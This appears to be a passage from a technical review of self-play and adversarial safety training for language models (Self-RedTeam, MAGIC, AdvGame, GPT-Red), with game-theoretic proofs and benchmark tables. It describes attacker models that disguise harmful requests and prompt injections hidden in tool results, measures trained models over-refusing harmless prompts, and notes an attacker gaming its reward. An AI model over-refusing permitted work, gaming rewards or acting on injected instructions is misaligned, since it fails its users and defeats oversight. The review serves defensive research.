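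More surprisingly, Red Queen Guard, which uses a single family of stories, had a lower mean than the much broader XGuard-Train. One possible reason is that its preference pairs include bad replies as well as good ones. Another is that it made the model more cautious in general, since the model trained on it answered only 71.1% of the PHTest prompts in full.

The developers respond differently to the problem of ageing data. Rahman and colleagues say X-Teaming can generate fresh conversations on demand, so nobody has to rely on the 2025 collection. Guo and colleagues keep retraining their attacker, but admit that it can't get far beyond the hand-written templates it started from. Yan and colleagues concede that their analysis is static and suggest repeated adversarial training as future work. Regenerating data is a reasonable but partial answer, because a generator can only supply the strategies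 it can find.

Attack data also need to be mixed with harmless data, because a model fine-tuned on attacks alone can learn to refuse harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this effect using single-turn attacks and models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the larger model on attacks alone reduced the attack success rate on one benchmark from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. But refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32–36%. The smaller model refused about half of the plain harmless prompts.

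Adding helpful data isn't enough, though. When Jiang and colleagues mixed Red Queen Guard with a similar amount of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harm, the 70-billion-parameter model's attack success rate was 26.0% instead of 1.3%. They blame inconsistent judgments by HH-RLHF's labellers and the two datasets' conflicting aims.

Harmless conversations that resemble attacks look more promising. Miah and colleagues made 600 of them by taking harmless but sensitive prompts from OR-Bench and writing up to three earlier turns that lead toward each. After a first stage of training on attacks and ordinary dialogues, their model answered 85.8% of PHTest prompts in full and had a mean attack success rate of 29.0%. After a second stage that included the sensitive conversations, it answered 93.0% in full, and the mean attack success rate fell to 14.5%. The second stage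 also switched to reinforcement learning, with rewards for assessing the user's intent correctly before answering, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new conversations alone.

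## Refusal training as a two-player game, and what the theorems guarantee

Training on collected conversations minimizes an average loss, so a strategy that makes up 0.1% of the collection has very little influence on the model. But an attacker who discovers that the strategy works can use it in every conversation. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 strategies in equal numbers. One model resists 999 of them perfectly and always fails against the last, while another resists each one 95% of the time. The first model has the better average, 99.9% against 95%, but a determined attacker would beat it every time.

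Robust reinforcement learning trains a policy for the worst conditions it might meet instead of typical ones, so it would favour the second model. Liu and colleagues apply this idea to refusals by treating training as a game between an attacker and a defender. They and others have proved theorems about such games. The guarantees cover every message an attacker could send, but their value depends on what counts as a safe reply and on whether training comes close to the game's solution.

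### Average, constrained and worst-case training

Let $x$ be what the model sees before it replies, either one message or a whole history, and let $r(x,y)$ be a judge's score for the reply $y$. Leaving aside the KL penalty, ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed collection of inputs. In the game, an attacker with policy $\pi_A$ supplies $x$ and a defender with policy $\pi_D$ replies. The attacker wants a low score and the defender wants a high one:

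$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D} V(\pi_A,\pi_D),\qquad V(\pi_A,\pi_D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\ y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. With finitely many possible messages and replies, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the value is the same whichever player chooses first, so the defender gains no advantage from choosing last in the formula. The solution therefore includes a defender that does as well as possible against its worst-case attacker.

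A constrained objective looks stricter than average-case training, but it also rests on averages. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, build on an earlier method called Safe RLHF, which maximizes expected helpfulness $J_R$ while keeping expected harm $J_C$ below a threshold $d$:

$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le d$$

Safe RLHF enforces the limit with a penalty weight that it keeps adjusting during training. Pandit and colleagues fix the weight $\lambda$ and apply the penalty only when the model exceeds the threshold:

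$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\max\big(J_C(\theta)-d,\ 0\big)$$

Pandit and colleagues prove that if every reward is at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy for this objective is at least as helpful as the best policy for the constrained problem, and exceeds the harm threshold by at most $\varepsilon$. The penalty for a larger violation would outweigh any possible gain in helpfulness. The proof implicitly assumes that the constrained solution has a non-negative reward. If rewards can range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the minimum $\lambda$ doubles to $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. They train with $\lambda=20$ and don't use $R_{\max}$, so it's unclear how tight the guarantee is for their model.

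The bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers only the average. If a harmful reply counts as 1, a safe one counts as 0 and $d$ is 5%, a model could fail every time against a strategy that makes up 4% of the training prompts and still satisfy the constraint. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average, and argue that a constraint on every reply would make the optimization brittle. Their experiments give some support to this argument. With a fixed weight of 30, every reply in the test fell in the safe region, but helpfulness dropped significantly.

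On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 single-message attacks, the Safe RLHF model gave safe replies to 57.0%. Changing only the objective, to use the fixed penalty, raised this to 67.5%, and changing only the model that scores harm raised it to 71.0%. The new model, which makes both changes, reached 91.5%. Better scoring therefore helped at least as much as the fixed penalty.

The paper has very little evidence about conversations. Human annotators judged five multi-turn scenarios, in which the new model failed twice and the Safe RLHF model three times. This is hardly evidence of any difference, though Pandit and colleagues call it a consistent edge. If the five failures were spread at random among the ten conversations, the new model would have two or fewer of them half the time. Two failures in five are also consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

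### Safety at a Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Liu and colleagues use this to justify their training method, Self-RedTeam, in which a single model acts as both players. Their theorem assumes that an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores 0 or more, and a bare refusal scores exactly 0 because it's safe but unhelpful.

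Let $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ be an equilibrium, and let $v(x)$ be the defender's expected score on message $x$. The proof has two steps:

1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which scores 0 whatever the attacker sends. At equilibrium no switch helps the defender, so its present score is at least 0.
2. The attacker could switch to sending one particular message $x_0$ every time, which would change the score to $v(x_0)$. No switch helps the attacker either, so $v(x_0)$ can't be lower than the present score.

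Together they give

$$v(x_0)\ \ge\ V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\ \ge\ V(\pi_A^*,\pi_{\text{refuse}})\ =\ 0$$

Since $x_0$ could be any message, the defender has a non-negative expected score on every message, including those that the attacker never sends.

Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the reply itself is guaranteed to be safe. That follows if the defender always gives the same reply to the same message. But a language model normally draws its reply at random, and then the proof covers only the average score of its replies. If a safe and helpful reply scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −1, a model could give unsafe replies half the time and still average 0.

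This can happen at a real equilibrium. Suppose there are only two messages. The defender's best response to the first is to refuse, which scores 0. For the second, a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −1. The attacker always sends the first message, and the defender refuses it. The defender would answer the second safely 60% of the time and unsafely 40%, for an average score of 0.2. The attacker has no reason to switch to the second message, because 0.2 is worse for it than 0. The defender has no reason to improve its answers to the second message, because the attacker never sends it. But anyone who did send it would get an unsafe answer 40% of the time.

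### What subgame perfection adds

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame perfect equilibrium. The defender sees the attacker's message before replying, and in this equilibrium it must respond as well as possible to each message, even one the attacker never sends. The attacker then does the best it can against that defender.

Wen and colleagues assume that every message $x$ has some fallback reply, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0. The highest score that any reply to $x$ can get, $M(x)$, is therefore also at least 0. The defender could always give a top-scoring reply, so the best possible expected score is $M(x)$. A defender that achieves this must give only top-scoring replies, because any chance of a lower-scoring reply would pull the average below $M(x)$. Every reply it might give to $x$ therefore scores at least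 0.

This version covers individual replies, whereas the Nash version covers only their average. In the two-message example, the defender would now have to give the safe answer to the second message every time.

This proof uses neither the attacker nor the zero-sum assumption. In effect, Wen and colleagues show that a defender with the best possible policy on every message is safe on every message, provided a safe reply is always available. The game is a way to search for messages on which the defender doesn't yet have such a policy, but the theorem doesn't establish how thorough that search will be.

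### How far the guarantees reach

Neither paper proves that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, and Wen and colleagues call the exact solution generally intractable for large language models. Getting close to an equilibrium would be nearly as good. If neither player could gain more than $\eta$ by switching strategies, the two steps of the Nash proof would give $v(x)\ge -2\eta$ for every message. But knowing $\eta$ requires knowing how much the best possible attacker could gain against the defender, which is what a safety guarantee is supposed to establish.

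In practice, researchers can only observe that their own attacker has stopped succeeding. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's rate of harmless replies stabilized near 100% during training, yet X-Teaming still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against their three trained Qwen2.5 models. Part of the reason may be that X-Teaming attacks over several turns, whereas their training game has only one message and one reply.

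Both theorems also define safety by the judge's score. A harmful reply that the judge misses counts as safe, so neither player gains by uncovering it. Judges can also flag safe replies as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues tested two harm-scoring models on 1,000 labelled replies. The one from Safe RLHF flagged 422 of the 466 safe replies as unsafe, while their own flagged 22 of them and missed 8 of the 534 unsafe replies. With the Safe RLHF model as judge, even a perfect solution of the game would steer a model away from most safe replies.

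A model that refuses everything satisfies both safety bounds. In the Nash version, refusing everything can be an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only requests for which no response scores higher than a refusal, the defender can't improve its score, and the attacker can't gain by sending a different message because every refused message scores 0. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium as long as the judge scores a helpful answer to a harmless request above a refusal.

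The training reward used by Liu and colleagues includes terms for formatting and for keeping the original intent of a request, which aren't part of the zero-sum game. In an appendix, they reinterpret these terms as rules about which policies the players may use. The attacker must remain capable of producing harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They say the theorem applies unchanged, which isn't quite right, because step 1 of the proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, and the new rules forbid that. Step 2 relies on an attacker that sends one message forever, which the rules may also forbid. One could repair step 1 by using a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely, but that defender would need to be able to tell them apart.

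### When harmful and harmless requests look alike

The reward that Liu and colleagues use in training has two main parts. One depends on whether the reply is harmful, and the other on whether the defender refused when it should have. With the value of each part set to 1, the defender's scores are:

| | Harmful reply | Safe answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 2 | 0 |

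If an attacker disguises a request so well that the judge labels it harmless, a harmful reply scores 0, the same as a refusal, so a non-negative score no longer means the reply is safe. A defender with the best possible policy would still choose the safe answer, which scores 2, but the bound in the Nash theorem doesn't require it to.

A harder problem arises when two users send the same words for different reasons, like the pharmacist and the poisoner. Suppose that the defender can't distinguish the two conversations, that a share $q$ of them is harmful, and that the scores reflect what each user really wants. Complying scores 2 with a harmless user and −2 with a harmful one. Refusing scores 0 and 2. The expected scores are

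$$\text{comply: } 2(1-q)-2q = 2-4q,\qquad \text{refuse: } 2q$$

so refusing is better whenever $q$ exceeds one third.

| Harmful share | Comply | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 33.3% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues start from 26,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and Wen and colleagues use 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts. If conversations that look alike are also split evenly between harmful and harmless, the best policy during training is to refuse them all. In real traffic, the harmful share of these conversations may be closer to 1%. A model that had learned to refuse them all would then score 0.02 per conversation instead of a possible 1.96, and nearly everyone it refused would be harmless.

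The assumption that scores depend on the user's real purpose fits MAGIC better than Self-RedTeam. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues base the refusal part of the reward on the original request, which the defender isn't given. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues have the judge label the rewritten message, so identical messages would normally get identical labels. This avoids contradictory training signals, but only because the judge isn't given the user's purpose either.

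Adjusting the two reward values wouldn't solve the problem. If the harmfulness part is worth $h$ and the refusal part $f$, refusing scores higher than complying in full once the probability $q$ that the user is harmful exceeds $f/(h+2f)$, which is below one half for any positive values. A defender that sees equal numbers of harmful and harmless look-alikes will therefore always score higher by refusing them than by complying in full. Changing the mix of training data would help. A safe partial answer might also help, since it scores 2 with a harmless user and 0 with a harmful one, an average of $2-2q$. This is better than full compliance whenever $q$ is above zero, and better than refusing whenever $q$ is below one half.

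### Why AdvGame drops the zero-sum assumption

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to the zero-sum game, that it makes the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker does well whenever the defender does badly. It can therefore win without obtaining anything harmful, by confusing the defender into replying with gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They argue that training then fails to find a good approximation of the equilibrium, and that the resulting defender isn't robust.

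In the AdvGame method, the attacker wins if it gets the defender to comply with a harmful request or decline a harmless one. Either way, it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and the attacker gains little from writing gibberish.

For each original request, the attacker writes two new versions, and a judge rejects any that change its meaning. The defender writes two replies to each remaining version. The judge prefers the more helpful reply if the request is harmless, and the better deflection if it is harmful. A deflection gives safe information on a neighbouring topic. The judge then compares the attacker's two versions by the replies they produced, using the opposite criteria, so the attacker does better when a harmless request is deflected or a harmful one gets a helpful reply. Both players learn from these preferences through DPO. They are separate models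 because Paulus and colleagues think that a model able to write harmful attacks will necessarily be unsafe as a defender.

Paulus and colleagues argue that this game has a unique equilibrium because the defender has a single best policy for each message, whatever the attacker does. But their argument assumes that this policy can depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, and they note in an appendix that the real defender has to infer both from the message. The real defender's best reply to an ambiguous message therefore depends on the attacker, because it depends on how often the attacker turns harmful and harmless requests into that message (the share $q$ from the look-alike example).

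Nor would reaching the equilibrium guarantee safety. Because of the KL penalty, the best defender has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the defender's reward, so any reply that was possible for the original model remains possible. With $\beta=0.1$, the value they use, a reply that scores one point less than another becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to it. That's usually enough. But if an attack made the original model 9,999 times likelier to comply than to deflect, and compliance scored one point less, the best defender would still comply 31% of the time.

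Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam. All the tests use single-message attacks. DAN is a collection of attacks found in use online, PAIR is an adaptive attacker that keeps rewriting its message, and GCG searches for text strings that needn't be readable. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
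|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack success* | | | | | | |
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| *Harmless requests answered* | | | | | | |
| WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
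| XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |

AdvGame reduced attack success much more than Self-RedTeam on most tests, though not against GCG on Qwen or DAN on Llama. Both models largely kept their general abilities. Their MMLU scores barely changed, and their scores on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares replies to difficult requests, rose by about six to seven points.

The Llama model's over-refusal is harder to excuse, because the share of WildJailbreak's harmless but attack-like prompts that it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. One would expect this kind of damage from the look-alike calculation, but Qwen lost only 5.6 points in the same game, so the choice of model evidently matters too. XSTest alone would not have revealed the problem, since Llama's score on it rose.

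It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from dropping the zero-sum assumption, because Paulus and colleagues describe no experiment that changes only that assumption. Their closest comparison is a version of AdvGame trained with GRPO, which differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in its non-zero-sum rewards and its separate attacker. On Qwen, attacks against the GRPO version succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam.

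Training the attacker helped, but other design choices made a larger difference. With an attacker that never learned to attack better, attack success on Qwen rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. It rose to 14.1% and 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, and to 19.9% and 49.5% when the models generated training text from their latest weights instead of a running average of recent ones. AdvGame kept most of its advantage without an adapting attacker.

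## Self-play training in practice

AdvGame's defender did almost as well on HarmBench when its attacker never improved, so it isn't obvious that training the attacker is worth the effort. Researchers who do train it argue that an attacker that adapts keeps supplying harder attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-Red* that fixed collections of attacks are limited in size, so a model can quickly overfit to their patterns and still give way to someone who changes approach. Liu and colleagues add that an attacker trained against a fixed model also overfits, because it specializes in weaknesses that the next version may not have.

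Memorization is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose replies all earn the same reward. Suppose the model draws four replies per prompt, as in Wen and colleagues' MAGIC, and each reply is either safe or harmful. A model that resists an attack 99% of the time will give four safe replies in about 96% of groups, so it learns from only about 4% of them. If a new version of the attack lowers the rate to 70%, about 75% of groups contain both safe and harmful replies. An attacker that is also being trained keeps looking for prompts that produce these mixed groups.

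*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and colleagues with introducing the practice of training one language model to attack another, in 2022. Perez and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning against a fixed target, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. In 2023, Ge and colleagues presented MART, which carried out automatic red-teaming over several rounds. Wen and colleagues class MART and Guo and colleagues' MTSA as methods whose attackers are still partly fixed or offline. In online self-play, by contrast, each new attack goes straight to the current defender, and both players learn from the result.

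### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, the same model plays both attacker and defender, under different instructions. Each game starts from a seed prompt, a plain request from the WildJailbreak dataset. Half the seeds are harmful, and the other half are harmless but resemble harmful requests in form. The attacker rewrites half of each kind before they go to the defender, and the defender receives the rest unchanged.

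The attacker has to disguise a harmful seed request without changing its purpose, and make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The harmless seeds keep the defender from winning by refusing everything.

Both players write out their reasoning before they act, in a passage that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. The attacker can plan how to disguise a request without revealing the plan, and the defender can consider what a request is for before choosing a reply.

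The judge is WildGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters. It labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. In the zero-sum part of the reward, the attacker gets the opposite of the defender's scores for harm and refusal. Two further terms lie outside it:

- **Format.** Each player gains if its output separates the reasoning from the answer correctly, and loses if it doesn't.
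- **Faithfulness.** The attacker gains if the judge gives the rewritten request the same label as the seed, and loses if the label has changed.

The faithfulness term keeps the mix of harmful and harmless requests balanced, but it also limits what the attacker can learn. Set every value to 1 and suppose that the seed is harmful:

| Outcome | Harm | Refusal | Format | Faithfulness | Attacker's total |
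|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees a harmful request, defender complies | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |
| Judge sees a harmful request, defender refuses | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Judge sees a harmless request, defender gives harmful help | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker receives no more reward for fooling both the defender and the judge than for failing. The reward therefore favours requests whose harmful purpose the judge can recognize, but many multi-turn attacks depend on messages that look innocent on their own.

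Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the rest of the batch instead of with other replies to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues found it important to compare rewards separately for each role. If the defender wins 90% of games, and a win scores +2 and a loss −2, pooling both players gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so every win counts +1 and every loss −1. Comparing rewards within each role makes each player learn most from its unusual games, because the attacker's rare wins count +3 and its many losses only −0.33, while the defender's rare losses count −3.

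Reinforcement learning alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation, so Liu and colleagues added supervised fine-tuning. They had the original model answer 15,000 harmless WildJailbreak prompts and 15,000 prompts from HelpSteer3, a general helpfulness dataset. They then gave the same model each prompt and answer and asked it to write reasoning that might have led to that answer. Training on these examples alongside the self-play game moves the trained model's answers back toward those of the original.

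### What self-play added

The most complete comparison uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. "Defender-only" means the model was trained by reinforcement learning only in the defender's role, on a fixed set of prompts. The first four columns of numbers show attack success rates in percent, the fifth shows the percentage of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts resembling attacks that the model answered, and the last shows its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

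| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender-only | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender-only, with fine-tuning | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with fine-tuning | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
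| Self-play, no hidden reasoning | 4.7 | 30.8 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 94.8 | 37.7 |

Self-play made this model more robust than defender-only training did, but it also led to two or three more needless refusals per hundred. The added fine-tuning restored the model's conversational ability but removed some of its robustness.

The smaller models gained less. With fine-tuning included, self-play beat defender-only training on WildJailbreak by 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but it did slightly worse on DAN and HarmBench for both models. The seeds came from WildJailbreak, so one would expect the largest gain there.

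The comparison also changes two things at once. Judging by the appendix, the defender-only model trained on plain requests, and only the self-play model trained on rewritten ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on disguised requests, which a fixed attacker could also supply.

Hidden reasoning has mixed effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, the version without it resisted attacks better than the final method and was almost as good at conversation, with no added fine-tuning. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the self-play model answered 85.2% of the harmless attack-like prompts with hidden reasoning and only 52.8% without it. In Wen and colleagues' own method on Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, requiring the defender to reason first cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered from 94.5% to 70.0%. None of these models had learned to reason at length before the experiments, so the results may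 not apply to current reasoning models.

Other teams have confirmed only some of Self-RedTeam's results. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam reduced the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 86.4% to 48.9% on WildJailbreak and from 39.0% to 22.2% on DAN. When Wen and colleagues tested the released model, they found a similar improvement on WildJailbreak, from 70.1% to 44.2%, but practically none on DAN, from 32.7% to 32.3%. Paulus and colleagues also found no improvement on DAN.

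### MAGIC: separate models and a trained start

Wen and colleagues object to using one model as both attacker and defender because the two roles have opposite goals. If $g_A$ is the weight change that would most help the attacker and $g_D$ the one that would most help the defender, a shared model's weights move in the direction $g_A+g_D$. The two changes partly cancel wherever they point in opposite directions.

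This needn't be a serious problem, since the model receives different instructions in each role and could learn to behave differently under each. None of the MAGIC ablations trains a shared model, so they don't test the objection. Liu and colleagues themselves report the best evidence for interference. In a sample of games, their Llama-3.1-8B model refused to write 25.3% of the attacks when playing the attacker, which they attribute to safety behaviour leaking from one role into the other. The rate was below 0.11% for the Qwen models, so the problem depends heavily on the starting model.

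Liu and colleagues defend the shared model because it needs about half the memory and because a model that attacks itself should find its own weaknesses instead of overfitting to another attacker's methods. Designers remain divided, and *ACEA* (2026), a survey of systems that train attackers and defenders together, lists examples of both designs.

MAGIC gives each role its own model and trains the attacker before self-play begins, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. Wen and colleagues started from SorryBench, a dataset of 440 unsafe requests, each rewritten in 20 styles. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning leading from each original to its rewritten version, and the attacker learned to imitate both the reasoning and the rewriting. It learned to make harmless requests look suspicious from another 20,000 examples.

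The two models then take turns training, switching every 15 steps. While the attacker is frozen, it writes one attack for each seed, and the defender writes four replies to it and learns from their relative scores. While the defender is frozen, the attacker writes four versions of each attack, gets one reply to each version, and learns from those replies.

Wen and colleagues call MAGIC a multi-turn framework, but its training loop has only one attack message per seed and one reply to each message. Training never includes a conversation in which the defender has already cooperated. MAGIC's multi-turn scores, like Self-RedTeam's, therefore measure how well single-turn training carries over to multi-turn conversations.

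MAGIC's reward has no faithfulness term. Because it takes its labels from the seeds, it gives full marks even to an attack that would fool any observer, but it also treats a request as harmful when the attacker has turned a harmful seed into a harmless request. In that case, with the values that Wen and colleagues use, 1 for harm and 0.5 for refusal, the defender scores 1.5 for refusing and only 0.5 for answering safely. The attacker loses less from a safe answer than from a refusal. It is instructed to keep the original meaning, but the reward doesn't enforce this, so careless rewriting could teach the defender to over-refuse. *CHASE* (2026), a later system that also trains both players with GRPO, reports eliminating such drift by multiplying the parts of the reward together, so that an attack can't make up for losing the original intent by scoring well elsewhere.

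### Two judges, two sizes of improvement

On most single-turn tests, MAGIC did much better than Self-RedTeam. For Qwen2.5-7B, it cut attack success on WildJailbreak to 19.8%, against 44.2% for Self-RedTeam, and on DAN to 4.3%, against 32.3%. Qwen3Guard, the classifier that judged these tests, had also supplied MAGIC's training reward. Wen and colleagues ran another set of tests with GPT-4o as the judge, including plain HarmBench requests with no attack added. The attack success rates on those requests, in percent, were:

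| Judge | Original Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 25.0 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 19.4 | 13.4 |

The two judges give similar results for the original model but very different ones for the trained models. Wen and colleagues attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's finer scale. MAGIC might also have learned to produce replies that Qwen3Guard in particular accepts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam was trained with WildGuard and shows a similar gap. Perhaps training against any safety classifier encourages replies that classifiers in general accept. The two test suites may also differ in other ways. MAGIC is ahead under both judges, but its improvement over the original model is about half as large under GPT-4o.

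### Removing the game

The MAGIC ablations separate the effect of training against a learning attacker from the effect of training on disguised requests in general. In "No game", the defender trains on plain requests. In "Frozen attacker", it trains against an attacker that stops learning after its warm-up. In "No warm-up", the attacker learns but has no warm-up first. The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and the share of the harmless prompts in it that resemble attacks that each model answered, both in percent.

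| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless answered | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 65.9 | 99.2 |
| No game | 2.4 | 49.6 | 7.3 | 51.2 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 2.8 | 68.0 |
| No warm-up | 8.0 | 87.6 | 4.1 | 84.0 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 28.1 | 95.6 |

The untrained Qwen2.5-7B answers 99.2% of harmless prompts. Training it with MAGIC lowers this to 96.8%, while training it without MAGIC's game lowers it to 49.6%. A model that has only seen plain requests apparently learns to refuse anything written in the style of an attack.

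However, of the trained versions of both models, attacks on this test succeeded most often against full MAGIC. Judging by these figures, the main benefit of the game is less over-refusal, although Wen and colleagues motivate it mostly by the need to keep up with new attacks. On Qwen, training against a frozen attacker provides much of this benefit, raising the share of harmless prompts answered from 49.6% to 91.6%. On Llama, the benefit depends far more on the attacker's learning.

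Some of the numbers are unreliable. The paper's main text gives 12.7% instead of 2.4% for attack success on Qwen without a game. The 12.7% matches the frozen attacker's figure and may be a copying error. The text also gives 14.7% instead of 28.1% for full MAGIC on Llama.

Removing the game also probably doesn't have to cause so much over-refusal. Liu and colleagues' defender-only models seem to have been trained on much the same kind of data, plain harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak, yet the Qwen2.5-7B version answered 98.5% of the attack-like harmless prompts and the Llama-3.1-8B version answered 95.2%. Liu and colleagues penalized drift from the original model and by default had the defender reason before replying, while Wen and colleagues set the drift penalty to zero and trained the defender without such reasoning. Either the penalty or the reasoning could have prevented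 the collapse, and both would be much simpler to add than a second model.

### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, applies self-play to far stronger models. The attacker started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its attacks are mainly prompt injections, meaning text that gets a model to follow instructions that conflict with what its developer or user wants. The text may be hidden in an email or web page that the model reads, or a chat user may type it to override the developer's rules.

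Wallace and colleagues describe a training loop with seven steps:

1. The system chooses a task, consisting of a conversation and some files, and picks one defender from a population of models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, such as a search or an email lookup. It gives the attacker a goal and some limited information, such as the user's latest message.
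3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, sees what happens, and submits a final version. The trial runs don't count.
4. Automatic checks examine the attack, and an invalid one earns a reward of zero.
5. The system inserts the final attack at the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The system scores both players. The attacker has to achieve its goal, and the defender has to resist and also complete the original task.
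7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The trial runs in step 3 let GPT-Red adapt its attack even when the final attack is a single piece of text. In a test with an untrained attacker, refining one attack through repeated queries succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

The population of defenders keeps the attacker from relying on one kind of attack. When Wallace and colleagues used a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders that have different strengths, the attacker has to look for the weaknesses of the one it faces. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others.

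The checks in step 4 deal with a common problem in reinforcement learning, where a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. For instance, an attacker model might change parts of the task that no real attacker could reach. Programs and language models reject such attacks, along with those that are too long or in the wrong format.

A smaller part of the training concerns refusals. Here the attacker tries to steer a user's conversation toward forbidden help, in one message or over several turns. A rubric measures how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe completion. An extra filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change such as a translation, because the reply would give the user nothing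 new. Another rejects conversations that don't look like something a real user would write.

With a graded harmfulness score instead of a yes-or-no label, a method such as GRPO can still learn from four replies that all count as safe but score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. But the score doesn't reward the defender for being helpful, and a bare refusal would always do well on it, so the other tasks in the training mix have to discourage over-refusal. Wallace and colleagues say they measured over-refusal in the resulting model, but they give no figure in their main text.

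They also tested whether the attacker needs to learn. Starting from a smaller GPT-5-series model, they trained defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could refine its attacks by querying the defender, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The third attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out prompt injections. This result is better evidence for self-play than the comparisons on small models, because the frozen attackers also gave the defender practice on disguised attacks. However, it covers only prompt injection.

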